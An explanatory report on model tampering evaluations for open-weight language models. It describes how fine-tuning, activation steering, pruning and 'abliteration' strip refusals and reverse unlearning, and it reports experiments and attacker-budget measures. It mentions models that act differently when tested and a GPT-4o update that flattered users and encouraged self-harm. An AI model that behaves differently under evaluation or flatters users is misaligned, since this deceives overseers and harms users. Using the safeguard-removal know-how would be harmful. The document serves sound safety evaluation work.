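# Model tampering evaluations as a requirement for frontier AI: testing open-weight models after they have been modified

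## What is a model tampering evaluation, and why does AI governance depend on evaluations?

A model tampering evaluation tests what an AI model can do, or how well its safeguards hold, after the tester has changed the model itself. In most safety tests, the tester sends requests to an unmodified model and counts the harmful answers. In a tampering evaluation, the tester first alters the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine how it behaves) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer). The method matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, because someone who wants harmful help from such a model can alter it as well as send it requests.

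### Weights, fine-tuning and release

Developers set the billions of weights in a large language model in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then adapts the base model, largely through fine-tuning, which means further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. For example, developers can fine-tune a general model to interpret radiological images or to decline requests for help with a weapon.

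Fine-tuning a model costs far less than developing one. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples. People without the money to build a model can therefore still afford to modify one if they have access to its weights.

Whether outsiders can modify a model depends on how the developer releases it. Some developers keep a model entirely private. Others offer it through an app or an API, which lets outside software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Some also let customers fine-tune the model through the API, while the weights stay on company machines. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights themselves. A fully open release adds the training data and code, which most "open source" AI models lack. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive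 licences and without the training code. This hardly matters for tampering, which requires only the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor who spoke to CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, compared a model to a helper that some companies let you take home, while others control your dealings with it.

There are good reasons to release a model's weights. Outside researchers can study its internals, hospitals and banks can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model that no company would adapt for them. But the same access also allows people to tamper with the model.

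### Two layers of safeguards

ChatGPT is a system made up of one or more models, an interface, content filters and other software. GPT-5 is a model inside it. Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights and put others around the model. They shape the weights by training the model to refuse harmful requests, and sometimes by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or trying to remove particular knowledge afterwards (unlearning). Around the model, they screen inputs and outputs, monitor usage, check who their customers are and ban accounts. They hope that where one safeguard fails, another will work.

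The outer layer helps when the developer controls access to the model. When Anthropic found that people had used its closed model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News. A person running a downloaded model at home has no account to ban. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and an honest business will probably use them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points out that anyone who holds the model can trivially disable them.

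The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the weights, and anyone who holds the weights can attack those too. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removing them laborious. Many people have already done it. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, returns more than 8,000 search results for "abliterated", a label for models altered to stop them refusing requests. Many of these are presumably variants of the same few originals, and the count doesn't measure how dangerous any of them is, but it does show that models without their safeguards are easy to find.

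### From threshold to release

Since 2023, a number of leading AI developers have published documents, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that explain how they will handle severe risks from their most advanced models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of the practice into law. The frameworks vary considerably in wording and strictness, but they share a common logic.

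1. Name a harm. The developer works out how a model could contribute to severe damage: a novice builds a biological weapon with its help, say. Most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour.
2. Set a capability threshold. The developer writes down the level of ability at which that harm becomes a serious prospect, such as meaningful assistance to someone without training.
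3. Evaluate the model. Testers use question sets, practical tasks and red-teaming, in which people or automated systems play the adversary, to find out whether the model has reached the threshold.
4. Apply safeguards. If it has, the developer owes stronger protections, for example tighter security, limits on access and real-time monitoring.
5. Decide on release. The developer judges the risk that is left and then releases the model, restricts it or holds it back.

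People who work on AI policy call steps 2 to 4 an if-then commitment. In the version of Meta's framework that Bengio and colleagues summarise, the company releases a model at the "moderate" risk level with appropriate mitigations, does not release one at "high", and stops development at "critical". The company's decision therefore depends on the model's risk level, which comes largely from step 3.

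So a mistake in the evaluation affects the decisions that depend on it. Suppose a model could walk a novice through a dangerous procedure, but it refuses to answer the testers' questions, so they record a low score and place it below the threshold. No stronger safeguards are required, the final judgement of risk starts from the wrong figure, and the developer releases the model without breaking any rules. The score is misleading because it mixes what the model can do with what it has learned to decline. Good testers try to separate the two through elicitation, the effort to bring out the most a model can do. An error in the other direction also does harm, since a developer that overrates the danger will withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

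Red-team results vary with the team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each. Bengio and colleagues caution that the risk may still be high when testers find nothing, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. One partial remedy is to apply heavier safeguards when in doubt, as several developers did in 2025 when they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold.

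A developer's internal testers can start early, repeat tests as training proceeds, and work with full access to the model's weights, but they work for a company that wants to release the model. Independent evaluators have less stake in the result, and they bring specialist knowledge and attack ideas that the developer may lack. However, they usually have limited access, which is a serious problem for tampering evaluations because someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot test what happens when its weights change. External checks on whether companies keep to their frameworks are still scarce, and no standard audit exists.

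### Why open release raises the stakes

A company that misjudges a closed model can often repair the damage. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluation after the launch found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released the same year and that had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI cannot withdraw that model in the same way. A closed model can become open at any time, but the change cannot be reversed, because anyone who has saved the file can keep it, run it and pass it on. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but this deters only casual users. The developer also cannot force a fix on people who do not want it.

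The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with it. There is no central log of requests, so no one can spot a pattern of abuse and trace it to a user. Monitoring a closed model helps its developer enforce rules against misuse, and can reveal that the pre-release evaluation was too optimistic. Without that later check, the developer of an open-weight model has to rely almost entirely on the evaluation being right.

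Most malicious users lack the skill to tamper with a model, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain that a capable team can strip the safeguards once and republish the result for ordinary users to download. Their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts potential actors into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tools to groups with resources comparable to the developer's own. The size of the largest models offers some protection, because modifying and running them takes serious hardware and expertise, but smaller models are less protected. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

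These three features also undermine the logic of the framework above, because many of the protections a developer would normally add at step 4 assume that it still controls access to the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that the threshold for an open-weight model should be lower than for a closed one. Their second conclusion, which is the basic argument for tampering evaluations, is that testers should assess the capability a well-resourced actor could extract by fine-tuning, rather than the capability of the model as released.

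### What counts as tampering

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, define tampering attacks as ones that modify a model's weights or its latent (that is, internal) activations. A jailbreak, in which the user finds a wording that gets past the refusals, falls outside the definition because the model stays the same. Tests that vary only the input are input-space evaluations, and they can show only that a model is at least as dangerous as the worst answer the tester obtained. The changes that researchers group under tampering, or study alongside it, include these:

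- Fine-tuning continues the model's training on new data, whether to adapt it to a job or to train away its refusals.
- Activation changes, often called steering, leave the weights as they are and shift the model's intermediate values while it runs.
- Weight editing alters selected weights directly, for instance to change something the model has learned.
- Pruning removes some of the weights, usually to make the model smaller and faster.
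- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- Distillation trains a second model on the outputs of the first, so that the second acquires many of the first one's abilities.
- Backdoor insertion plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

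Many of these modifications are routine engineering, and they can weaken safeguards unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training. Quantization, which people use mainly to save memory, can weaken unlearning. But nearly all research on tamper resistance is about fine-tuning, and much less is known about how well purpose-built defences withstand an adversary's pruning, merging or distillation.

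### Capability after tampering, and resistance to it

Two different questions go by the name of tampering evaluation, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

One thing a model tampering evaluation can measure is how capable a model becomes after someone modifies it. The tester acts as a competent attacker, removing the model's refusals and perhaps training it further in a dangerous field, then measures what it can do. The result is a capability level that the tester can compare with a threshold. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested them this way using malicious fine-tuning, which simulates what a hostile user might attempt, and reported that the altered models did not reach its high capability thresholds. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them.

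A tampering evaluation also measures how much effort the safeguards can withstand, which researchers call tamper resistance. They measure this effort in training examples, training steps, computing power, skill or money. Che and colleagues, for example, found that they could reverse the leading unlearning methods within 16 steps of fine-tuning, a very small amount of training.

A model can resist tampering well and still be dangerous once modified, or the reverse. A small model might lose its refusals in minutes and still be harmless because it has no dangerous capabilities. A far more capable model might withstand thousands of steps of fine-tuning and still be a bad candidate for release, since Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model can also appear resistant because it is damaged. One unlearning method that Che and colleagues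 tested held up well against fine-tuning, but the models it produced had trouble writing fluently, so the resistance was worth little. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for standardised tampering tests, therefore measures a model's general usefulness after tampering as well as its harmfulness.

Capability after tampering belongs to step 3 of the five steps, where the developer compares the model with a threshold. Tamper resistance belongs to steps 4 and 5, because it determines how much a safeguard in the weights should count when the developer estimates the remaining risk. A developer that reports only tamper resistance has not shown whether the model reaches the threshold.

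### How the idea developed

The idea grew out of research in 2023. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten examples could jailbreak GPT-3.5, a closed OpenAI model that customers could fine-tune through an API. The same year, Simon Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 chat model. Developers were slow to adjust their testing. Che and colleagues note that Meta did not report any tampering in its red-teaming before it released either Llama 2 or Llama 3.

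Much of the research in 2024 either proposed defences, such as unlearning methods and training meant to survive fine-tuning, or attacked them by recovering the supposedly missing knowledge. In February 2025, Che and colleagues proposed testing models under stresses beyond those that prompts can impose, following the safety-engineering principle that a building must bear several times its expected load. They argued that this would also help with closed models, since tampering might expose weaknesses that some future prompt could exploit. OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss followed that August.

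By 2026 such proposals had more institutional backing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. One of its priorities for open-weight models is testing for worst-case misuse before release, including deliberate retraining for harm. It estimates that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the closed frontier, depending on the capability. Tse and colleagues went further and called worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step for open-weight release, even though one of the two organisations behind their document releases such models itself.

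In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four criteria for evaluating open-weight models in proportion to their distinct risks. They reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026 and found that one met all four criteria and most met none.

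## Why are tests that only vary the prompt not enough for open-weight models?

An input-space evaluation can reveal only the model's worst answer to the prompts that testers tried. People who download the weights can also modify the model, and trying more prompts on the original doesn't show what the modified version would do.

### The lower-bound argument

Yarin Gal's *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations* (2024) describes a hypothetical test of whether a cooking assistant gives dangerous advice. The tester asks how to get french fries out of a fryer and a cake out of an oven. With an ordinary prompt, the assistant safely recommends a utensil and gloves. If the tester adds that the kitchen has no utensils, the assistant suggests using fingers for the fries. If there are no gloves either, both answers are dangerous. The measured risk rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 because the tester changes the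 prompt, while the assistant stays the same. Any such score is therefore a lower bound on the true risk, because someone with more time or imagination might find a worse prompt.

Testers can't close this gap by trying every possible prompt. Che and colleagues point out that there are far more possible strings of 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) than particles in the known universe.

Publishing the weights opens another gap. To see how the two relate, suppose that a model gets a score on a fixed set of dangerous tasks, and that a higher score means more danger. Three quantities matter:

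- T is the highest score that the tester got from the prompts they tried.
- W is the highest score that any possible prompt would get from the unmodified model.
- R(B) is the highest score that anyone could get with any prompt and any modification costing no more than B.

B is the attacker budget: the data, compute, skill and time that the test grants its simulated attacker. T can't exceed W, because the prompts that the tester tried are among the possible ones. W can't exceed R(B), because an attacker is free to leave the model alone, which costs nothing. So

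T ≤ W ≤ R(B).

Testing with more prompts brings the most harmful behavior found closer to the most harmful behavior that any prompt can elicit from the unmodified model. It doesn't change the gap between that behavior and the most harmful behavior someone could elicit after modifying the model with a given amount of resources, which is what matters for an open-weight model.

The inequality holds even when the distance is small. If a model never learned anything dangerous, and B is too small to teach it, then W and R(B) could both be low. Prompt tests are still useful, because if T is already above a capability threshold, then so is R(B), and nobody needs to tamper with the model to know it. In one version of their abstract, Che and colleagues write that input-output tests "cannot evaluate" realistic risks from open-weight models, but on the website of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI,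 the government's AI testing body) they write "cannot fully evaluate". The softer wording is right, because a prompt test can show that an open-weight model is too dangerous, but not that it is safe enough.

These bounds also apply to test scores, not to harm in the world. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a demonstrated capability as conclusive evidence that the system can do at least that much, but warns that it's unclear how far a capability shown in one context carries over to another. Correct answers to hazardous biology questions show that a model has the knowledge to answer them, but not that it could guide someone through laboratory work.

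### Tampering tests give a lower bound too

Tampering tests also give only a lower bound on the risk of a released model, R(B). A tester who tries several modifications learns the highest score among them, but another modification within the same budget might score higher. T is a lower bound on W for the same reason. Tse and colleagues write that standard input-output tests give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, whereas tampering simulations provide "tighter upper bounds". The claim about upper bounds is wrong for the risk of a released model.

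Testers can't try every modification either. Casper and colleagues note that even a standard fine-tuning attack can vary in several ways, including training length and algorithm, and that its success depends heavily on the training data. Safeguards that hold against some kinds of tampering fail against others. Nobody yet has a general account of which attacks a tester needs to run, and running all of them would cost too much.

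The phrase "upper bounds" is partly right, because a tampering result can be higher than W. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score to 0.66, and no prompt, known or unknown, could get more than 0.50 from the unmodified model. The tampering result would then safely overestimate what prompts can do. But the tester doesn't know W, so whether tampering overestimates it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between models. Che and colleagues claim only that tampering results can "offer conservative estimates" of how well prompt attacks will do, which is defensible.

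A developer can show that a model crosses a threshold by tampering with it once and measuring a high score. To show that a model stays below the threshold, the developer has to tamper with it, measure a low score, and then argue that a better attacker wouldn't have scored much higher. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's study of its gpt-oss models, addresses this last step by considering how much stronger elicitation could raise the scores and how easily someone could carry it out after release. This requires a judgement about attackers that test scores can inform but not settle.

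### The main experiment

Che and colleagues made the fullest comparison of the two kinds of test. They used eight unlearning methods to try to remove knowledge of hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta. Each method trained the model on up to 1,600 passages of text to forget and up to 1,600 passages of general text to retain. They saved eight versions at even intervals during each method's training, which gave them 64 models, and added one that another team had already published.

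They then attacked all 65 models in 11 ways and measured how much hazardous knowledge each attack recovered. For this they used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Five of the attacks changed only the input. Two used the model's gradients to search for effective strings of text, one searched using the probability the model assigned to the text, one used a second language model to propose and revise additions to the prompt, and one was a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

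The other six attacks tampered with the model. Two altered its activations, one pruned some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it. One fine-tuning attack used only ordinary encyclopaedia text, to test the effect of harmless training. The other two used biology papers, one updating all of the model's weights and the other training only a small set of added weights.

Each attack had to work for every question at once. Without this rule, an attacker could have searched for a string that pushed the model towards the right letter on one question, and a higher score wouldn't have meant that the model knew any biology.

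Every unlearning method failed against at least one attack, and fine-tuning was the most effective. Tampering recovered more than 30 percentage points of accuracy for every method that left the model generally useful. A single fine-tuning step, which updates the weights once, raised accuracy by over 25 points for six of the eight methods. One update is far too little to teach a model a field of biology, so the methods must have left most of the knowledge in the weights and only made it hard to reach.

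The paper's headline figure for undoing unlearning is 16 steps, but its appendix lists a few runs that lasted 25 or 50. This discrepancy is fairly unimportant given the single-step result.

Tampering also took little compute. The gradient-guided prompt searches ran text through the model thousands of times, while the researchers put the fine-tuning attacks at 16 forward passes or fewer, plus as many backward passes. Passes are an imperfect measure of compute because the length of the text varied. Still, enough compute for a serious prompt search would easily have covered the more damaging fine-tuning attacks as well.

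### A score that would mislead a regulator

The table shows the best version of the model each method produced. The first three columns of figures give the share of hazardous biology questions the model answered correctly, where guessing would get about 0.25. The last column gives Che and colleagues' unlearning score, which summarises how well each method removed the knowledge while keeping the model useful.

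| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Erasure of language memory | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PullBack and project | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Random misdirection | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Representation noising | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
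| Random misdirection with latent adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Representation rerouting, which trains the model to divert its internal processing when a hazardous topic comes up, has the highest unlearning score. The formula is

unlearning score = (hazardous knowledge lost − general usefulness lost) ÷ (accuracy of the original model − accuracy of guessing).

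A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on hazardous biology and is as good as before at everything else. For representation rerouting, the calculation goes like this:

1. Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 0.70 to 0.26, a loss of 0.44.
2. General usefulness is a weighted average of three tests: a quarter each for MMLU and AGIEval, which are multiple-choice exams, and a half for MT-Bench, which also shows whether the model can write fluently. The original model got 0.64, 0.41 and 0.78, which average to 0.6525. The altered model got 0.61, 0.44 and 0.76, which average to 0.6425. The loss is 0.01.
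3. The most accuracy that the model could have lost is 0.70 − 0.25 = 0.45.
4. The score is (0.44 − 0.01) ÷ 0.45 = 0.96.

The formula doesn't account for attacks. A regulator who saw a score of 0.96 out of a maximum of 1 might conclude that the hazardous knowledge was almost gone. Prompt tests would support this conclusion, because replacing the 0.26 in the formula with the accuracy after the best prompt attack (0.28) only lowers the score to 0.91. Using the accuracy after the best tampering attack (0.66) lowers it to 0.07, assuming that usefulness doesn't change. Tampering restored 0.40 of the 0.44 in accuracy that the model had lost, or about 91%. Che and colleagues print the attack results next to the score and don't present it as a measure of security, but someone else might quote the score without those results.

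Suppose the regulator let developers release a model only if its accuracy on this test stayed below 0.40 under attack (a figure invented for illustration). All eight unlearned models would pass if testers used only prompts, but if testers tampered with the models, only the one made with tamper attack resistance would pass, and it has trouble writing fluently.

Prompt tests can also rank models in the wrong order. Representation rerouting looks safer than random misdirection under prompt attacks, scoring 0.28 against 0.34 (lower is safer). After tampering, it is less safe, scoring 0.66 against 0.57. The two methods with the highest unlearning scores rank sixth and last of the eight after tampering.

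Casper and colleagues worry that, without common tampering evaluations, developers have an incentive to game the tests with superficial safeguards. Gal compares AI evaluation to vehicle emissions testing, where Volkswagen's cars ran cleanly in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. Even without cheating, a developer who picks whichever method does best on prompt tests could end up with a safeguard that one training step can remove.

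### Can tampering stand in for prompts that nobody has found yet?

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could help estimate W, the worst that any prompt could do to an unmodified model. Nobody can test a prompt attack that doesn't exist yet, so they used their five prompt attacks as stand-ins for future ones and checked how well the tampering results predicted the results of those five.

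For 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two biology fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much hazardous knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a UK AISI prompt attack that only those affiliated with the institute had seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. This is the better test because the people who designed the rest of the experiment couldn't have tuned it, even unintentionally, to suit an attack they hadn't seen. The result is still strong, but for five models fine-tuning underestimated what this attack could recover. The best prompt attack also beat the best tampering attack, 0.75 to 0.71, on the original Llama model, which isn't one of the 65 and had no suppressed knowledge for fine-tuning to recover.

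Che and colleagues also compared how well the 11 attacks worked across models, using principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many measurements. Three dimensions accounted for 89% of the variation. They would have accounted for far less if each attack had exploited an unrelated weakness. The weaknesses seem to overlap, so testing one kind of attack can reveal something about another.

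The success rates of the prompt attacks correlated strongly with each other, at between 0.78 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Tampering attacks correlated less with prompt attacks and with each other. So a tester who has run four prompt attacks will probably learn little from a fifth, and more from a tampering attack.

Che and colleagues tried to predict the success of the worst prompt attack on each model from the results of four other attacks. Their predictions correlated with the true values at r = 0.77 when all four were prompt attacks, and at r = 0.83 when the four could include tampering attacks. This is a modest improvement, from about 59% of the variation explained to 69%. The researchers think it understates the real benefit, because their two most effective prompt attacks closely resemble each other, whereas a new attack in the real world might not resemble any that testers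 have. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Tampering results helped predict only the worst case, and gave no consistent help in predicting how well prompt attacks would do on average.

### The same attacks on models trained to refuse

In a separate experiment on refusal training, Che and colleagues tested nine existing models based on the same Llama model. Eight were meant to refuse harmful requests, and the ninth had been trained to comply with everything. This time they measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, using another program to grade the answers.

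The attacks worked on all of the safety-trained models, and fine-tuning was particularly effective. The better fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models, and the exception was a model that already complied with everything. Three dimensions explained 96% of the variation. With only nine models, though, the researchers found no clear correlation between tampering and prompt attacks, and this evidence is much more limited than the evidence on unlearning.

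It also contains the best counterexample to the idea that tampering results set an upper bound on what prompts can achieve. Haize Labs supplied a proprietary prompt attack that works over several turns of conversation. The tampering attacks, including fine-tuning, used only one turn and generally did no better. Their results did correlate with those of the prompt attack, so they gave some indication of which models were weakest.

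### How far the findings reach

Every model in both experiments descends from one model with eight billion parameters (weights), and Che and colleagues say that other models may behave differently. Using one family was reasonable because it let them compare many methods under the same conditions, but the percentages above aren't predictions for a model a hundred times larger. The inequality applies to any model because it doesn't depend on an experiment, but testers have to find out how far apart W and R(B) are for each model.

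The multiple-choice format is another limitation, because a model can pick the right answer from four options without being able to explain a procedure, notice a mistake or adapt to a user's situation. When tampering raises accuracy from 0.26 to 0.66, it shows that an unlearning method failed, but not that the model is dangerous at 0.66 or that the original was dangerous at 0.70.

The results may not carry over from one set of questions to another either. The researchers tried using the tampering results on WMDP-Bio to predict scores on a separate biology test from UK AISI, after allowing for each model's original WMDP-Bio score, but most of the correlations were weak. Tampering gave them some information about other attacks on the same task, but little about other tasks. A developer therefore can't infer how a tampered model would do at cyberattacks from its results on a biology test.

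### What this means for closed models

The argument so far concerns models that anyone can download, but parts of it apply to closed ones as well.

Customers who fine-tune a closed model through an API choose the training data, though they never hold the weights. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that such services can override a hosted model's safety guardrails. Unlike an open-weight developer, the company can screen the data and refuse a job, which gives it some protection. But Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting disguised harmful training data as an unsolved problem. A company that sells fine-tuning should therefore estimate R(B) for a customer's budget, with its screening switched on.

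Thieves could also steal a closed model's weights, which would make it an open-weight model for them. Anyone able to steal a leading developer's weights probably also has a large budget for modifying them. Testing the finished product with prompts, while its filters are in place, therefore shows very little about what a theft would lead to.

If a closed model stays closed, the remaining risk is that testers miss a prompt that makes it misbehave. Srivastava (2026), in the single-author preprint *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how inaccurate a tester's estimate of harm can be when a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that is rare in tests but common in real use. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000. A tester who draws 1,000 prompts at random has about a 10% chance of including it, and would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance.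 Suppose also that half of all prompts in real use contain the trigger, and that it raises the model's harm score to 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Then no method of estimating the average harm in real use from those 1,000 answers can guarantee an expected error below about 0.11.

These worst-case proofs establish that prompt testing would fail for a model built in this way, but they aren't evidence that any actual model is. They also concern average harm in use, whereas Che and colleagues look at the worst case. Srivastava finds that a tester who can examine the model's internals can estimate the risk if they have a good enough detector for the trigger and can sample prompts from real use. This supports giving testers access to a model's internals, but it doesn't show that tampering in particular would find the trigger.

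Tampering tests also give indirect evidence about prompts that testers didn't foresee. If a little fine-tuning brings back hazardous knowledge, the knowledge is still in the model, and a future prompt might reach it. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it compared gpt-oss with a closed model, o3. It tested a version of o3 trained to be helpful without refusing, and treated the scores as a proxy for what an adversary could get from o3 through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts.

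For a closed model, a result like this is a warning but shouldn't settle how risky the model is. Perhaps no prompt will recover what fine-tuning recovers, and Che and colleagues concede that the two kinds of attack may work through different mechanisms. The company's filters and monitoring might also catch a prompt that works. Judging every closed model by its fine-tuned score would therefore overstate the risk of many of them. This objection has much less force for an open-weight model, because its users can fine-tune it.

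### Modified copies in circulation

R(B) can rise after release for people with small budgets, because once a skilled team has published a modified copy, anyone can download it.

Such copies are becoming more common. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered in one particular way to stop them refusing, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026. The developer of one program for making such copies told the Financial Times that people had used it to produce more than 3,500 of them, which had been downloaded 13 million times, according to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Both figures are his own, and the same person can download a model many times. None of these counts includes copies that people make but don't share.

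## How is a tampering evaluation designed and run?

To estimate R(B), the highest score anyone could get from a model with a given budget, a tester has to choose which harm to measure, how large a budget to assume and which modifications to try. These choices can decide the result. In one *TamperBench* experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with a defence called Booster, then fine-tuned it to stop refusing harmful requests. With a small fine-tuning budget, the defended model scored only 0.07 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.56 for the undefended model. With a larger budget, the defended model reached at least 0.82. Nobody can limit real attackers to the smaller budget, so a developer who reported only the first result would badly mislead people about the risk of an open release.

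### Choosing the harm and the actor

Testers usually choose a harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, from the developer's safety framework. Ideally, they would give the model realistic dangerous requests and compare its answers with those of experts. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) say they know of no benchmark that does this, and warn that publishing one could be a security risk. Instead, they separately measure the model's dangerous knowledge and its willingness to comply with dangerous requests.

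For knowledge, they use WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which includes the biology questions described earlier. Most of the questions are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. In case one does, the tester looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A to D and counts the likeliest letter as its answer. For willingness, the researchers had a language model write 1,111 open-ended requests for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. An automated grader judges whether the tested model complies. They then multiply the two results:

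effective dangerous capability = accuracy on the knowledge questions × share of harmful requests the model complies with.

A model that gets 80% of the questions right and complies with half of the requests scores 0.40. The score is a rough proxy, as Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge. It would overstate the danger of a model that is worse at dangerous tasks than at harmless questions about the same subject. A model that knows nothing but complies with every request would still score about 0.25 by guessing.

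The tester also has to decide whose tampering to test for. A malicious user might train the model on examples of the harmful help they want. A business might fine-tune it for ordinary work, weaken its refusals by accident and publish the result for others to misuse. Dombrowski and colleagues tested both cases. After they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 51 harmful examples, the share of biological weapons requests it complied with rose from almost none to 73%. When they instead used 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of which were refusals, it complied with 86%, so a test limited to malicious users would have missed the worse result.

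The attacker may also have documents or a search engine. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of their models' training data, but found that the models could still use such information when it was in the prompt. None of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. If a realistic attacker can look things up, the test should let the model do so too.

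### Setting the attacker budget

In the Booster experiment, the small budget allowed at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. The larger budget allowed up to 1,024 steps on entirely harmful data. More data can also help an attacker who already has enough steps. In a separate *TamperBench* comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best harmfulness scores from about 0.63 to about 0.70.

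To measure capability after tampering, a tester fixes the budget. To measure tamper resistance, they fix a level of danger and find the budget needed to reach it. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, define tamper resistance precisely for fine-tuning. Let L(t) be the model's average error on the attacker's task after t training updates, and let ε be the error at which the attack counts as a success. Then

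resistance to attack A = the smallest t for which L(t) ≤ ε.

If the attacker can choose among several attacks, the model's resistance is the smallest number of steps that any of them needs to succeed. A claim that a model "resists 10,000 steps" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task, the level of success and the attacks that the tester tried.

### Steps, tokens, compute and money

Researchers don't agree on a unit for tamper resistance, which makes their results hard to compare. Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort among the competing measures.

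Training steps are the most common unit for measuring an attack and perhaps the worst, because the attacker chooses the batch size, which is the number of examples the model processes for each weight update. Ten thousand steps with small batches could take less computation than one thousand with large ones.

The number of steps can also change when the model's behaviour stays the same. Rosati and colleagues rewrote a model's weights in a mathematically equivalent form, so that it would give the same answers. The original took a median of 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy on the hazardous biology questions in its training set, while the rewritten version took 225. Someone who looked only at the step counts might conclude that the rewritten version had a better safeguard, although the rewrite had neither added nor removed any knowledge.

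Counting examples measures how much material an attacker has to collect, but a one-line answer and a ten-page paper both count as one example. Counting tokens accounts for length, but not for how useful the text is.

Measuring attacks by compute also accounts for the size of the model. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compares different kinds of prompt attack by counting arithmetic operations, including those used by any helper model that proposes prompts and any judge that grades the answers. A tester could measure tampering the same way and compare an hour of prompt searching directly with an hour of fine-tuning.

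Costs in dollars are easier for policymakers to interpret. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what it would cost to find a reusable jailbreak for a model. But it gives separate estimates for an attacker who screens candidates cheaply and one who tests every candidate in full, so even a dollar figure depends on assumptions about the attacker's skill. A safeguard that costs $1,000 to remove this year could also cost much less to remove in two years, even if nobody finds a better attack.

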